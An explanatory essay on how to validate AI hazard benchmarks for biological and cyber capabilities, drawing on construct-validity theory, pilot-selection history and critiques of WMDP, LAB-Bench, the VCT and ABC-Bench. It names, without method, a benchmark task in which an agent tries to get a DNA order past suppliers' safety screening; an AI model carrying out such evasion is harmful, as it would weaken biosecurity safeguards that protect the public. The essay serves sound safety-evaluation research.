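# Validating AI hazard benchmarks when no harm outcome can be observed

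## Why hazard tests lack an outcome to check against

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, meant to show whether an AI model has knowledge or skill that could help someone cause biological, chemical or cyber harm. A program or a human grader marks the model's attempts, and the score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. AI developers run these benchmarks on new models and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

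Validation is finding out what a score means. The most direct way is to compare scores with the outcome the test should predict. For a hazard benchmark, that outcome would be an attack, and there are almost no attacks to compare with.

Five benchmarks give an idea of the range:

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024); *The WMDP Benchmark*, as they published it, has 3,668 questions.
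- LAB-Bench covers everyday biology research, such as reading figures or finding the error in a laboratory protocol, mostly by multiple choice. Models have come close to the maximum on some parts, and Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, followed it with a harder set of more than 1,900 tasks.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, without explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results on part of it.
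- ABC-Bench, by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gives AI agents (models that can run code and use software tools) three practical tasks in molecular biology, one of them with plain potential for misuse.
- ExploitGym, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, has 898 tasks built from real software flaws. The agent starts from an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working attack inside a contained environment.

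### A test with an outcome: choosing pilots

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces chose pilots with a battery of written and apparatus tests, combining the results into a single grade from 1 to 9. The Army's psychologists followed about 185,000 men into primary flying school and found that those with higher grades failed less often. But the Army had been turning low scorers away, so nobody could tell how those men would have flown. Flanagan (1948) describes in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* how his group asked the Army to admit a large group of applicants whatever their test results. Some officers objected that the procedures seemed to work well and that a study might reveal serious defects in them, but the Army approved it.

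In the end, 1,143 men entered pilot training. The flying schools did not receive their grades, so instructors could not pass or fail a man because of his grade. Of the trainees, 265 (23 percent) qualified as pilots. None of those with a grade of 1 qualified, and about a quarter of those with a 4 or a 5 did. The schools eliminated very few of those with an 8 or a 9.

The criterion here, meaning the outcome outside the test that the score should predict, was whether a man qualified as a pilot. This criterion is imperfect because a man can pass flying school and still do badly in combat. But the Army could observe it for every man, and many men passed and many failed. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) cites later estimates of $50,000 to $80,000 for each person who fails US Air Force pilot training. That cost is a good reason to improve the test, but an air force can afford it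 to find out how well the scores predict who qualifies.

### Why hazard tests have no such record

The equivalent study of a hazard benchmark would record the scores of several models and count the mass-casualty attacks that people had carried out with each model's help. Such attacks are so rare that the count would be zero for all the models, or nearly all. A correlation coefficient is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it is undefined if every model has the same outcome, because the standard deviation of the outcome is then zero. A single attack would help little, because the result would then depend entirely on where one model ranked.

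The absence of attacks does not show that the models are safe. Suppose that twenty models have each been in public use for a year and no attack has followed. If each model carried the same independent yearly risk p of leading to an attack, the chance of seeing no attack would be (1 − p)²⁰. That chance drops below 5 percent only when p is above about 14 percent, so the record is compatible with both a negligible risk and a yearly risk of one in ten per model.

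The Army produced the failures it needed by admitting men it expected to fail. Nobody may do the same for mass harm, because that would mean giving dangerous people access to a model and waiting to see what happened. Researchers can substitute a harmless task for the harmful one. For example, Liu and colleagues used a laboratory robot to run code written by a model, and the robot correctly assembled harmless DNA in all three experiments. Correct assembly is a useful criterion for laboratory automation, but it is far from a criterion for mass harm.

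Records that do exist are often secret. States do not publish the files of their weapons programmes, and police and intelligence services have reasons to keep quiet about plots they stopped. Li and colleagues point out that AI developers also keep many details of their hazard evaluations private.

Even if an attacker had used an AI model, it would be hard to attribute the attack to the model. An investigator would have to show that the attack would have failed, or never have started, without it. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity group SecureBio, suggests that the first offenders will probably be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help. The model's contribution is hardest to prove in such cases. Biological attacks are also hard to investigate in general. The inquiries into the anthrax letters sent in the United States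 in 2001 and into Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, took years.

Even a complete and public record of attacks would be a poor measure of what a model can do, because the number of attacks also depends on how many people want to attack, policing, access to materials and the safeguards around the model. A very capable model with good safeguards could be linked to fewer attacks than a weak model with none. Cyber harm is a partial exception, because attacks on computers are more frequent and researchers can stage them on isolated systems.

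### What psychologists did without a criterion

Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality tests. A test that predicts graduation from flying school can be checked against who graduates, but no event in a person's life constitutes anxiety. An anxiety test could be compared with a psychiatrist's rating, but that rating may be no more accurate than the test, because the psychiatrist also works from a limited sample of behaviour.

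Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test, and introduced the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They described a construct as an attribute that we can't observe directly but suppose people have and assume is reflected in their test performance. They held that construct validation is necessary whenever no criterion or defined body of content is accepted as fully adequate to define the quality being measured.

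They illustrated the method with an invented test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That number needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating, but it does if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks for further results that would differ between the two interpretations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. Correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. None of these results is the criterion, but together they make anxiety the more plausible interpretation, provided that the current theory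 of anxiety predicts the correlations that were found and doesn't predict any that were absent.

Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations a nomological network. Its laws, some of them only statistical, connect a construct with other constructs and with things one can observe. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or the network can't be tested. The investigator must also state the network clearly enough for other people to reject it. Cronbach and Meehl sharply criticized test developers who offered plausible explanations in its place, and insisted that nobody can maintain a claim about a construct against repeated negative results.

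The result is a matter of degree. In another of their examples, a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. The same test correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, which suggests a lower bound of 36 percent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 percent of the variation. They called the lower figure tentative, since the two measures might also share something irrelevant, but the range is still more informative than a verdict of "valid" or "not valid".

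All of this was about people. Applying it to AI models requires assuming that they also have abilities stable enough to show up across different tasks, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity evidence

Evaluators should check whether a test's scores are consistent before asking what they measure. Reliability is the share of the variance in models' observed scores that comes from real differences between the models rather than measurement error. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the error has one of 4, reliability is 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.80. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a multiple-choice test in which the longest option is always correct could rank models very consistently by their skill at noticing long options.

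The American professional bodies for education, psychology and educational measurement jointly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use (quoted in Shepard, 2016). On this definition, it makes little sense to call WMDP or the VCT valid without specifying the interpretation and use, because one interpretation of a VCT score may have good support while a more ambitious one has none.

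*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts the usual kinds of validity to AI tests. The table lists the five that matter most here, with a virology benchmark as the example.

| Kind of evidence | Question | What support would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items represent the abilities and steps named in the threat? | Experts find questions for every laboratory stage that the threat involves |
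| Internal structure | Do the items relate to one another as the theory of the ability predicts? | Models that do well on one kind of troubleshooting tend to do well on related kinds |
| Convergent | Do different tests of the same construct agree? | Models come out in a similar order on written questions and on practical tasks |
| Discriminant | Does the test measure something other than constructs it should be distinct from? | Scores in mathematics and coding do not fully predict the virology score |
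| Criterion | Does the score predict an outcome outside the test? | People working with higher-scoring models succeed more often in a laboratory |

Criterion evidence is predictive if the outcome is measured after the test, as with the pilots, and concurrent if both are measured at about the same time. Theorists disagree on whether the five are separate kinds of validity or, as the professional bodies hold, sources of evidence for a single judgement, but the checks are much the same either way.

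AI benchmarks in general come with little of this evidence. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only about half came with a justification that they measure what they should, and only 16 percent used statistical tests in their comparisons.

### Score, ability and harm

Discussions of hazard benchmarks often run three claims together:

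- The model scores high on the test.
- The model has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- The ability raises the chance that somebody causes serious harm.

In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues gave biologists up to five hours for each task, and every model they tested scored higher than the median biologist. This does not by itself show that the models are better at molecular biology, because the biologists lost marks for programming errors as well as biological ones. The designers intended to measure biology combined with software skill, so the programming errors belong in the comparison, but they distort it for a reader who takes the score to measure biology alone. The scores also don't establish whether the models bring an attack any closer, and the designers note that their three tasks leave out some steps of the pathway they have in mind.

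The same help from a model can raise the chance of harm by very different amounts, depending on what the user can already do. Suppose a plan has two steps, and a person has a 50 percent chance of completing one and a 1 percent chance of completing the other. A model that raises the 50 percent to 90 percent raises the chance of overall success from 0.5 percent to 0.9 percent. For someone who has already mastered the harder step, the same help raises it from 50 percent to 90 percent. No benchmark score shows which case applies. Determining that requires knowledge of attackers, materials and defences, and SecureBio acknowledges that the link between test performance and potential harm is still poorly understood.

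Construct validation mainly checks whether a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. It can show that models reach high scores by picking up cues in the answer options, or that a virology test mostly reflects a model's general capability, but it cannot by itself establish how likely an attack is.

Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. The claim about low scores holds only if the model performed as well as it could. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models refused every attempt at the task with the most obvious potential for misuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Weak prompts or missing tools can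 also hide an ability. SecureBio considers missing a dangerous ability much worse than raising a false alarm, so evaluators need good evidence that the ability is absent before they treat a low score as reassuring.

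## Stating what a hazard score means and what it should predict

In construct validation, the evaluator writes down two things before looking at the scores: the construct, which is the ability the test should measure, and the results to expect if the scores reflect it. Someone who looks at the scores first can find a meaning for almost any pattern in them.

Salaudeen and colleagues advise evaluators to start by deciding whether a claim concerns something they can measure directly or a construct, and how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, so that claim needs more support.

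The VCT and a companion test, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, come close to testing the claim that a model can help a person troubleshoot virology laboratory work, that is, work out why an experiment failed and what to change. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the companion test as a test of practical knowledge about working with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a high priority. But in both tests the model only answers questions and does not assist a person.

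A written definition might be "given an account of a failed virology experiment, the model identifies the likely cause and tells a person with basic laboratory training how to correct it." This wording prevents several disputes about the results. The ability includes explaining clearly, because a person has to be able to use the advice. Willingness to answer is not part of the ability, so a refusal counts as missing information rather than a wrong answer. The definition also excludes planning an experiment and obtaining materials, so a high score is not evidence of ability in either.

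### Three accounts of what makes a score valid

Theorists disagree about what the rest of the statement has to establish. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from its nomological network, the set of expected relations around it. Their best argument is the history of temperature. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometer readings only roughly matched felt warmth, but observers agreed closely on them, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later used the kinetic theory of heat to explain why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first checked it against. A hazard evaluator can likewise start with virologists' opinions of a model's advice without treating them as the final standard.

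Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a new construct has few relations at first, but they insisted that its users share substantially the same network of relations. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean assaulting people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. The same would happen with "help with virology" if a developer meant fixing failed steps and a government reviewer meant planning a whole project.

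Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and to the actions they base on it. The professional bodies' definition of validity builds on the same idea. This idea fits hazard tests well because developers run them to make decisions. For example, a virology score may justify testing a model more closely but not releasing it without safeguards.

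Messick also named two faults in tests. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow, as a virology test would be if it only asked about growing cells. Construct-irrelevant variance means the scores partly reflect something other than what the test is meant to measure. For example, clues in the format can make questions too easy, and difficult reading can make a test of subject knowledge too hard. What counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, skill in explaining clearly would contaminate a test of virology knowledge but belongs in a test of the ability to help someone.

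Messick also held that when small samples or unreliable criteria rule out a study comparing scores with an outcome, validation can rely more on other evidence, provided that evidence supports a compelling argument. Michael Kane later gave such arguments a standard form, in which a chain of inferences leads from test performance to a decision and each inference needs support.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This standard is useful for AI models because their skills in tax law and virology probably improve together as developers build larger models and train them better. A tax-law test might then correlate strongly with a virology test, and even with success in a laboratory, but it would still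 measure skill in tax law. The paper concludes that validation research should study the processes that lead from the attribute to the score, instead of the attribute's relations with other attributes. For a virology test, that could mean changing one decisive laboratory detail in a question and checking whether the model's diagnosis changes.

Lin (2027) makes the same point in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. A model can agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but good statistics on such answers don't establish what in the model, if anything, the score refers to. This is less of a problem for troubleshooting than for worry, because a correct diagnosis of a failed experiment is itself a sample of the ability being measured, whereas a statement about worrying only reports a state that the model may not have.

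### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three accounts and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's for current research on language models. He grants that Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid difficult questions about whether constructs are real, but finds that they help little in working out what a complex ability is.

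Freiesleben's objection to Borsboom is that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge or adding numbers. Freiesleben considers this too fragmentary to support claims about broad abilities. He still thinks people can talk about measuring such abilities before better evidence arrives, because the vocabulary helps them describe and predict what models do.

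Borsboom objected that psychologists' networks contain too few relations to single out one construct, since many different attributes would fit them. Freiesleben answers that this is a problem with sparse networks, not with the approach. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but running another benchmark on the same language model is easy.

Borsboom also held that correlations are never enough, whatever their size. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. If no such structure exists, he thinks the fit still gives some justification for using psychological terms. But a tax-law test could fit a network of vague positive correlations, so the argument works only if the network includes predictions that such a test would fail.

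Freiesleben divides the work into four steps, using reasoning as his example of an ability. First, the evaluator writes the network, which lists the tasks that make up the ability, their weights and the ability's expected relations to others. Freiesleben bases his example on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely supported account of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Second, the evaluator builds a benchmark for each task and checks that its items represent the task, that the models have not already seen them, and that independent benchmarks of the same task agree. Third, the evaluator combines the task scores into a weighted average for each of many models and compares the correlations with those expected in the network. Reasoning, for example, should rise with working memory and be unrelated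 to emotional intelligence. Fourth, the evaluator investigates any conflict, revises the benchmarks or the network, and repeats the process.

### Whether the case carries over to hazard tests

Reasoning is a favourable example because psychologists have tested it in people for decades. "Ability to assist with a biological weapon" has no comparable theory. Nobody has measured that ability across a population, established how much each component contributes, or found which other abilities correlate with it. The ability also depends on who receives the assistance and what they can already do. An evaluator who wrote a network for it would be guessing at nearly every relation and would learn very little from a wrong guess.

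Even a mature theory of a human ability might mislead when applied to models. Freiesleben admits that reasoning may relate to a model's other abilities differently than it does to a person's, and Lin recommends building computational analogues, which keep a construct's theoretical role but allow for different mechanisms. For virology troubleshooting, the evaluator should keep the expectation that models with more of the ability diagnose failures that other models miss, but drop expectations based on how people learn, such as the assumption that anyone who can explain a rare fault will also notice an obvious one.

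Two other parts of Freiesleben's case are weaker for hazard benchmarks. Extra public benchmarks are cheap to run, but the owners of hazardous test questions restrict access to them, models sometimes refuse to answer, and experiments with people are expensive. He also expects distinct abilities to be uncorrelated. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found a dominant common factor that appears to stand in for model size. If size raises nearly every score, the prediction for virology and hacking should be a weaker correlation rather than none.

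Freiesleben himself says that the network account would benefit from Messick and Kane's approach once people consider the legal or ethical implications of scores. Those implications already matter for hazard benchmarks, because developers use the scores to choose safeguards. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to use a network to define what a score means and a separate argument to connect it to a decision. Following Borsboom, they can also require some evidence of how a model produces its answers. It also makes sense to start with a narrow construct such as virology troubleshooting, which also lacks a mature theory, but whose tasks virologists can list and whose expected correlates they can name.

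### Five predictions for virology troubleshooting

Suppose an evaluator has scores for 30 models on a virology troubleshooting test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The cut-offs below are invented for illustration.

1. Strong positive correlation with a differently formatted test of the same skill: at least 0.80 between the multiple-choice scores and scores on questions where the model writes its own diagnosis. The prediction concerns the order of the models, because a harder format can lower every score without changing who does best. Failure would suggest that the format drives one of the scores, or that recognizing a correct diagnosis and producing one are separate abilities. In the second case the written test matters more for the claim, since a person with a failed experiment has no list of options to offer the model.

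2. Weaker positive correlation with cyber tests: at least 0.15 below the figure in prediction 1. Some correlation is normal, because both subjects draw on general ability. If a cyber test tracks the virology score as closely as another virology test does, the score mostly shows how capable the model is overall. To make the comparison fair, the cyber test should also use written answers. Otherwise a method effect, meaning agreement that comes from a shared format, could inflate the cyber correlation.

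3. A positive remainder after general ability is removed. Suppose each virology test correlates 0.85 with a general ability score based on benchmarks without any biology. General ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, between the two virology tests, so they need to agree more closely than that. Failure would mean that the scores carry no detectable information specific to virology. It would not show that the models lack the skill. If the general factor stands in for size, as Kearns suggests, and larger models also know more virology, then removing the factor removes some virology as well.

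4. A fall to chance when the question is hidden and the model sees only the options. Chance is 25 percent here, and a model that guesses would get 33 or more of the 100 questions right less than 5 percent of the time, so 33 is the cut-off. A higher result usually means that the options contain clues and that the ordinary score is too high. There is a more innocent possibility, which is that a model with real knowledge of virology sees that only one option would make sense in any laboratory. Reading the affected questions should help to tell these apart.

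5. A negative relation between the model's score and people's errors: on the steps that the questions cover, people working with a high-scoring model make at least a quarter fewer errors than people working with a low-scoring one. This is the only prediction that includes the person named in the claim. If it fails, the model may be able to answer exam questions without being able to help, or people may describe their problem badly, ignore good advice or lack the manual skill to follow it. If errors fall just as much on steps that the questions don't cover, the benefit probably comes from the model's general helpfulness.

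Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different outcomes than to the same number about similar ones. The first three predictions all depend on correlations between benchmark scores, and one flaw, such as models having seen the questions in training, could distort them all. The experiment with people is much less exposed to that flaw, so a successful prediction there would add more evidence than agreement with another set of questions.

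The relations must also hold when the procedure changes slightly. Lin reports that trivial edits to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, have changed models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and that correlations between measures can vary with the model and the wording. An evaluator should therefore repeat the tests with several equivalent prompts and require each prediction to hold for most of them.

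### When a prediction fails

Each of the failures just described has more than one possible cause. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was badly designed. In their example, theory predicts that a certain sign will be more common in paranoid patients' answers to the Rorschach inkblot test, but it isn't. Either the sign or the theory of paranoia could be at fault, and the researcher knows only that the link between them is unreliable.

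OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored above the human average of 40 percent on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI also rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about errors in laboratory protocols to require short written answers. On those, every model scored below the 42 percent median of 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. Models may be better at virology than at general laboratory protocols, the written answers may have been harder for models than for people, or the two groups of people may have differed in skill. The two results don't show which explanation is correct.

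A network with several predictions helps narrow down the possible explanations when one fails, because each prediction relies on different assumptions. The combination of successes and failures suggests which assumptions to check first.

| Result | First thing to suspect | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 fail | Clues in the multiple-choice options | Replace the affected questions and compare the formats again |
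| 1 fails, 4 holds | Faulty marking of written answers, or two separate abilities | Have virologists re-mark a sample without knowing which model wrote it |
| 1 holds, 3 fails | Both tests mainly reflect general ability | Repeat with a different measure of general ability |
| 1 to 4 hold, 5 fails | Something between the model's advice and the person's actions | Read the conversations to see whether people received correct advice |

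Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark before the theory, because machine learning benchmark design is still immature. This is a reasonable starting point, but developers can abuse it. A developer whose model has scored high on a hazard test has a motive to discount the result, and can always point to some flaw in the test. If the flaw is serious enough to discredit the score, the developer still doesn't know whether the model has the ability.

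### Fixing predictions and cut-offs in advance

Evaluators can protect almost any network from a failed prediction by adding an exception after they see the results. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests and finds that only four of them, including vocabulary and general information, correlate with one another. The psychologist decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a block puzzle explained entirely in mime correlates strongly with the same four subtests, and the definition has to change again. Each revision is reasonable but redefines the construct. If prediction 1 fails and a virology evaluator responds by saying that the test measures "recognition of correct diagnoses", the evaluator has dropped the claim about helping a person, and anyone who relied on that claim needs to know.

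Cronbach and Meehl permitted such repairs only if the investigator tests the revised network on fresh data, normally before publishing it. Otherwise the network may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample. For AI models, fresh data means questions or models not used in the revision. New models appear often, though a model from the same family as the old ones is a weaker test than one from a different developer.

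Before scoring anything, the evaluator should record which models to include, which prompts and tools they get, how to treat refusals, which statistic to calculate and what to conclude from each outcome. Suppose prediction 1 comes out at 0.62 when refusals count as wrong answers and at 0.83 when they are left out. An evaluator who chose between these after seeing the results could report either a failure or a success. If there were no real relation and an evaluator tried ten independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Analyses of the same scores overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5 percent.

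A cut-off is useful only if the prediction could plausibly miss it. Most benchmark scores rise together, so a prediction of "a positive correlation" between two virology tests would be hard to miss. The cut-off should be set where a rival explanation predicts a different result, as the 0.72 in prediction 3 is.

Setting it in advance can also reveal that a study is too small. If the two virology tests correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.85 with general ability, their partial correlation with general ability held constant is (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.28. With 30 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.59. Excluding zero would take about 50 models, and more if many of them are closely related. An evaluator who does this calculation first knows that 30 models will probably leave prediction 3 undecided, and won't mistake an inconclusive result for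 a failure.

The record should also state what the developer will decide if the evidence is inconclusive. Cronbach and Meehl held that nobody is justified in basing final decisions on a test until the evidence for it is in. If a developer is unwilling to delay a model's release that long, it can commit beforehand to keeping the stricter safeguards until the predictions have been properly tested. Before running the test, the developer can publish its predictions or leave a dated copy with an outside body. This does not reveal hazardous questions, because the predictions consist of correlations, error rates and cut-offs.

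## Checking that the questions cover the threat

Scores on two virology tests can correlate strongly even if neither test includes questions about obtaining materials, so the correlation won't reveal that gap. An evaluator can find it by comparing the questions with the threat. This check of content coverage needs no model scores, which means evaluators can do it before any statistical analysis.

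### Building a coverage table

A coverage table has a row for each step of a threat scenario and a column for each kind of ability, namely knowledge of facts, troubleshooting, design and hands-on skill. Four general steps are enough for a first table: planning, acquisition, production and delivery. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis advises policymakers to work out how biological harm would come about in each scenario before they assemble safeguards, and evaluators need to do the same before they judge a test. Evaluators should also specify the attacker, because a state laboratory and a few amateurs need help with different things.

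Two experts then place each item in a cell without seeing each other's choices. They go by what a test-taker has to do, not by the topic. For example, a question about a failed experiment belongs under facts if a textbook gives the answer. Items that fit none of the steps go in a row of their own. An invented biology test with 100 items might come out like this:

| Step | Facts | Troubleshooting | Design | Hands-on skill |
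|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquisition | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 31 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Delivery | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Empty cells are a sign of what Messick called construct underrepresentation. This test has no questions about solving problems during acquisition or delivery, so skill at either would not raise a model's score. The empty rows don't matter if the developer claims only to measure the troubleshooting of laboratory experiments, because the 22 questions in one cell are the relevant ones. They do undermine a claim that a low score means the model can't help with an attack.

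Cells with many items need a closer reading. The 31 production facts may be specific to the threat, or they may be cell biology that any undergraduate learns, in which case the test partly measures general knowledge of biology. The 12 items outside every step almost certainly measure that general knowledge. But a high count can also be deliberate, because one step may be harder or more important than the others. Evaluators can more easily tell whether a high count was deliberate if they write down the share of items each cell should have before counting.

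Crowding also distorts the total score. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of the 62 production items right and 25 percent of the 26 items on the other three steps. Its score on these 88 items is 71 percent, but the average of its four step scores is only 41 percent. Nobody knows how much each step should count, so it is better to report a score for each one.

The experts' agreement should be reported too. If both assigned items to cells in the proportions above, they would agree on about 19 of the 100 items by chance. If they agree on 80, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.75. A much lower kappa would mean that the rows or columns are too vague to support any conclusion about gaps.

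### Four real tests

Going by the designers' descriptions, the best-known biology tests fall roughly as follows.

| Test | Where most questions fall | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology part) | Facts about planning and production | Design, troubleshooting, delivery |
| LAB-Bench | General laboratory research, partly relevant to production | Anything specific to an attack |
| VCT | Troubleshooting in production | Planning, acquisition, delivery |
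| ABC-Bench | Design in acquisition and early production | Planning, delivery, work that needs no code |

Li and colleagues started from a threat when they built WMDP. Their biological scenario begins with an idea, continues through repeated designing, building and testing, and ends with release. They wrote questions on knowledge that leads to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team deleted those that experts flagged as sensitive. For the release stage, they included historical cases but deliberately added nothing about pandemic agents.

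WMDP was also meant to test unlearning, a way of removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. The team therefore chose mainly offensive knowledge, since removing knowledge of biosafety would hurt legitimate users. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) find that the questions often resemble a science quiz and suggest that the focus on unlearning may be the reason. The unlearning results also hint that the questions overlap with harmless material. After unlearning, one model's score fell from 76 to 31 percent on WMDP's biology questions, but also from 57 to 28 percent on an ordinary virology exam. The hazardous and ordinary knowledge may be hard to separate, or the method may have removed more than it needed to.

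Li and colleagues deliberately concentrated WMDP's cyber questions on finding software flaws and preparing attacks on them, because this is often the hardest part of an attack. In a version of the paper that counts 4,157 questions, more than in the released set, these topics account for 1,455 of the 2,225 cyber questions. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, meaning gathering information about a target. There is a good reason for this emphasis, but a model could improve greatly at reconnaissance with little change in its total score.

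LAB-Bench was designed to test whether models are useful research assistants, so many of its questions belong in the "none of these" row. Even the relevant ones can be hard to classify. In the ProtocolQA part, models have to find errors that were inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A question that seems to test troubleshooting may therefore only test whether the model knows the published version.

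The VCT comes much closer to practical work. Its designers worked with 57 virologists, and many of the questions grew out of niche problems in the virologists' own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). As first published, the test has 322 questions, many with images. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts seldom write down. The AI Frontiers article goes further and argues that the VCT appears to settle the doubts about WMDP's emphasis on theory. The VCT fills one important cell of the table, but its questions are about laboratory work and leave out overtly hazardous material, so almost all the other cells stay empty.

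Liu and colleagues chose ABC-Bench's three tasks as steps on a path to a hazardous DNA sequence. The agent designs DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, tries to get a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening, and writes code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The researchers list six kinds of capability that matter for biosecurity. The tasks test two of them and leave out four, including buying materials and analysing data. They consider the most important limit on coverage to be that an agent can complete the tasks largely by programming.

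### Epoch AI's critique and the state of saturation

Ho and Berg looked for what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests by June 2025 and found nothing for four of them. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, and the most common sets were the VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Much of the public evidence about these companies' models therefore had the same gaps as those three sets.

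They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that a model could enable amateurs to develop a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4, because the results could not rule that out. These conclusions are compatible because poor coverage weakens the case that a model is safe at least as much as the case that it is dangerous.

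They judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high for the tests to separate them. Nothing since then has reversed that. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that several models match or exceed experts on WMDP's biology questions, and LAB-Bench already has a harder successor. At one point they also call the public tests "essentially entirely saturated", which was too strong even in 2025, when the best VCT score they reported was 43.8 percent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54 percent for that OpenAI model. Models passed the average virologist on the VCT long ago, but the test can still register improvement.

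Newer tests are also saturating quickly. ABC-Bench came out a year after the critique, and two of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested already had perfect scores on the robot task. Saturated questions can't show that a new model is more capable than the previous one, even if they make a table cell look well covered.

### Starting from the attacker

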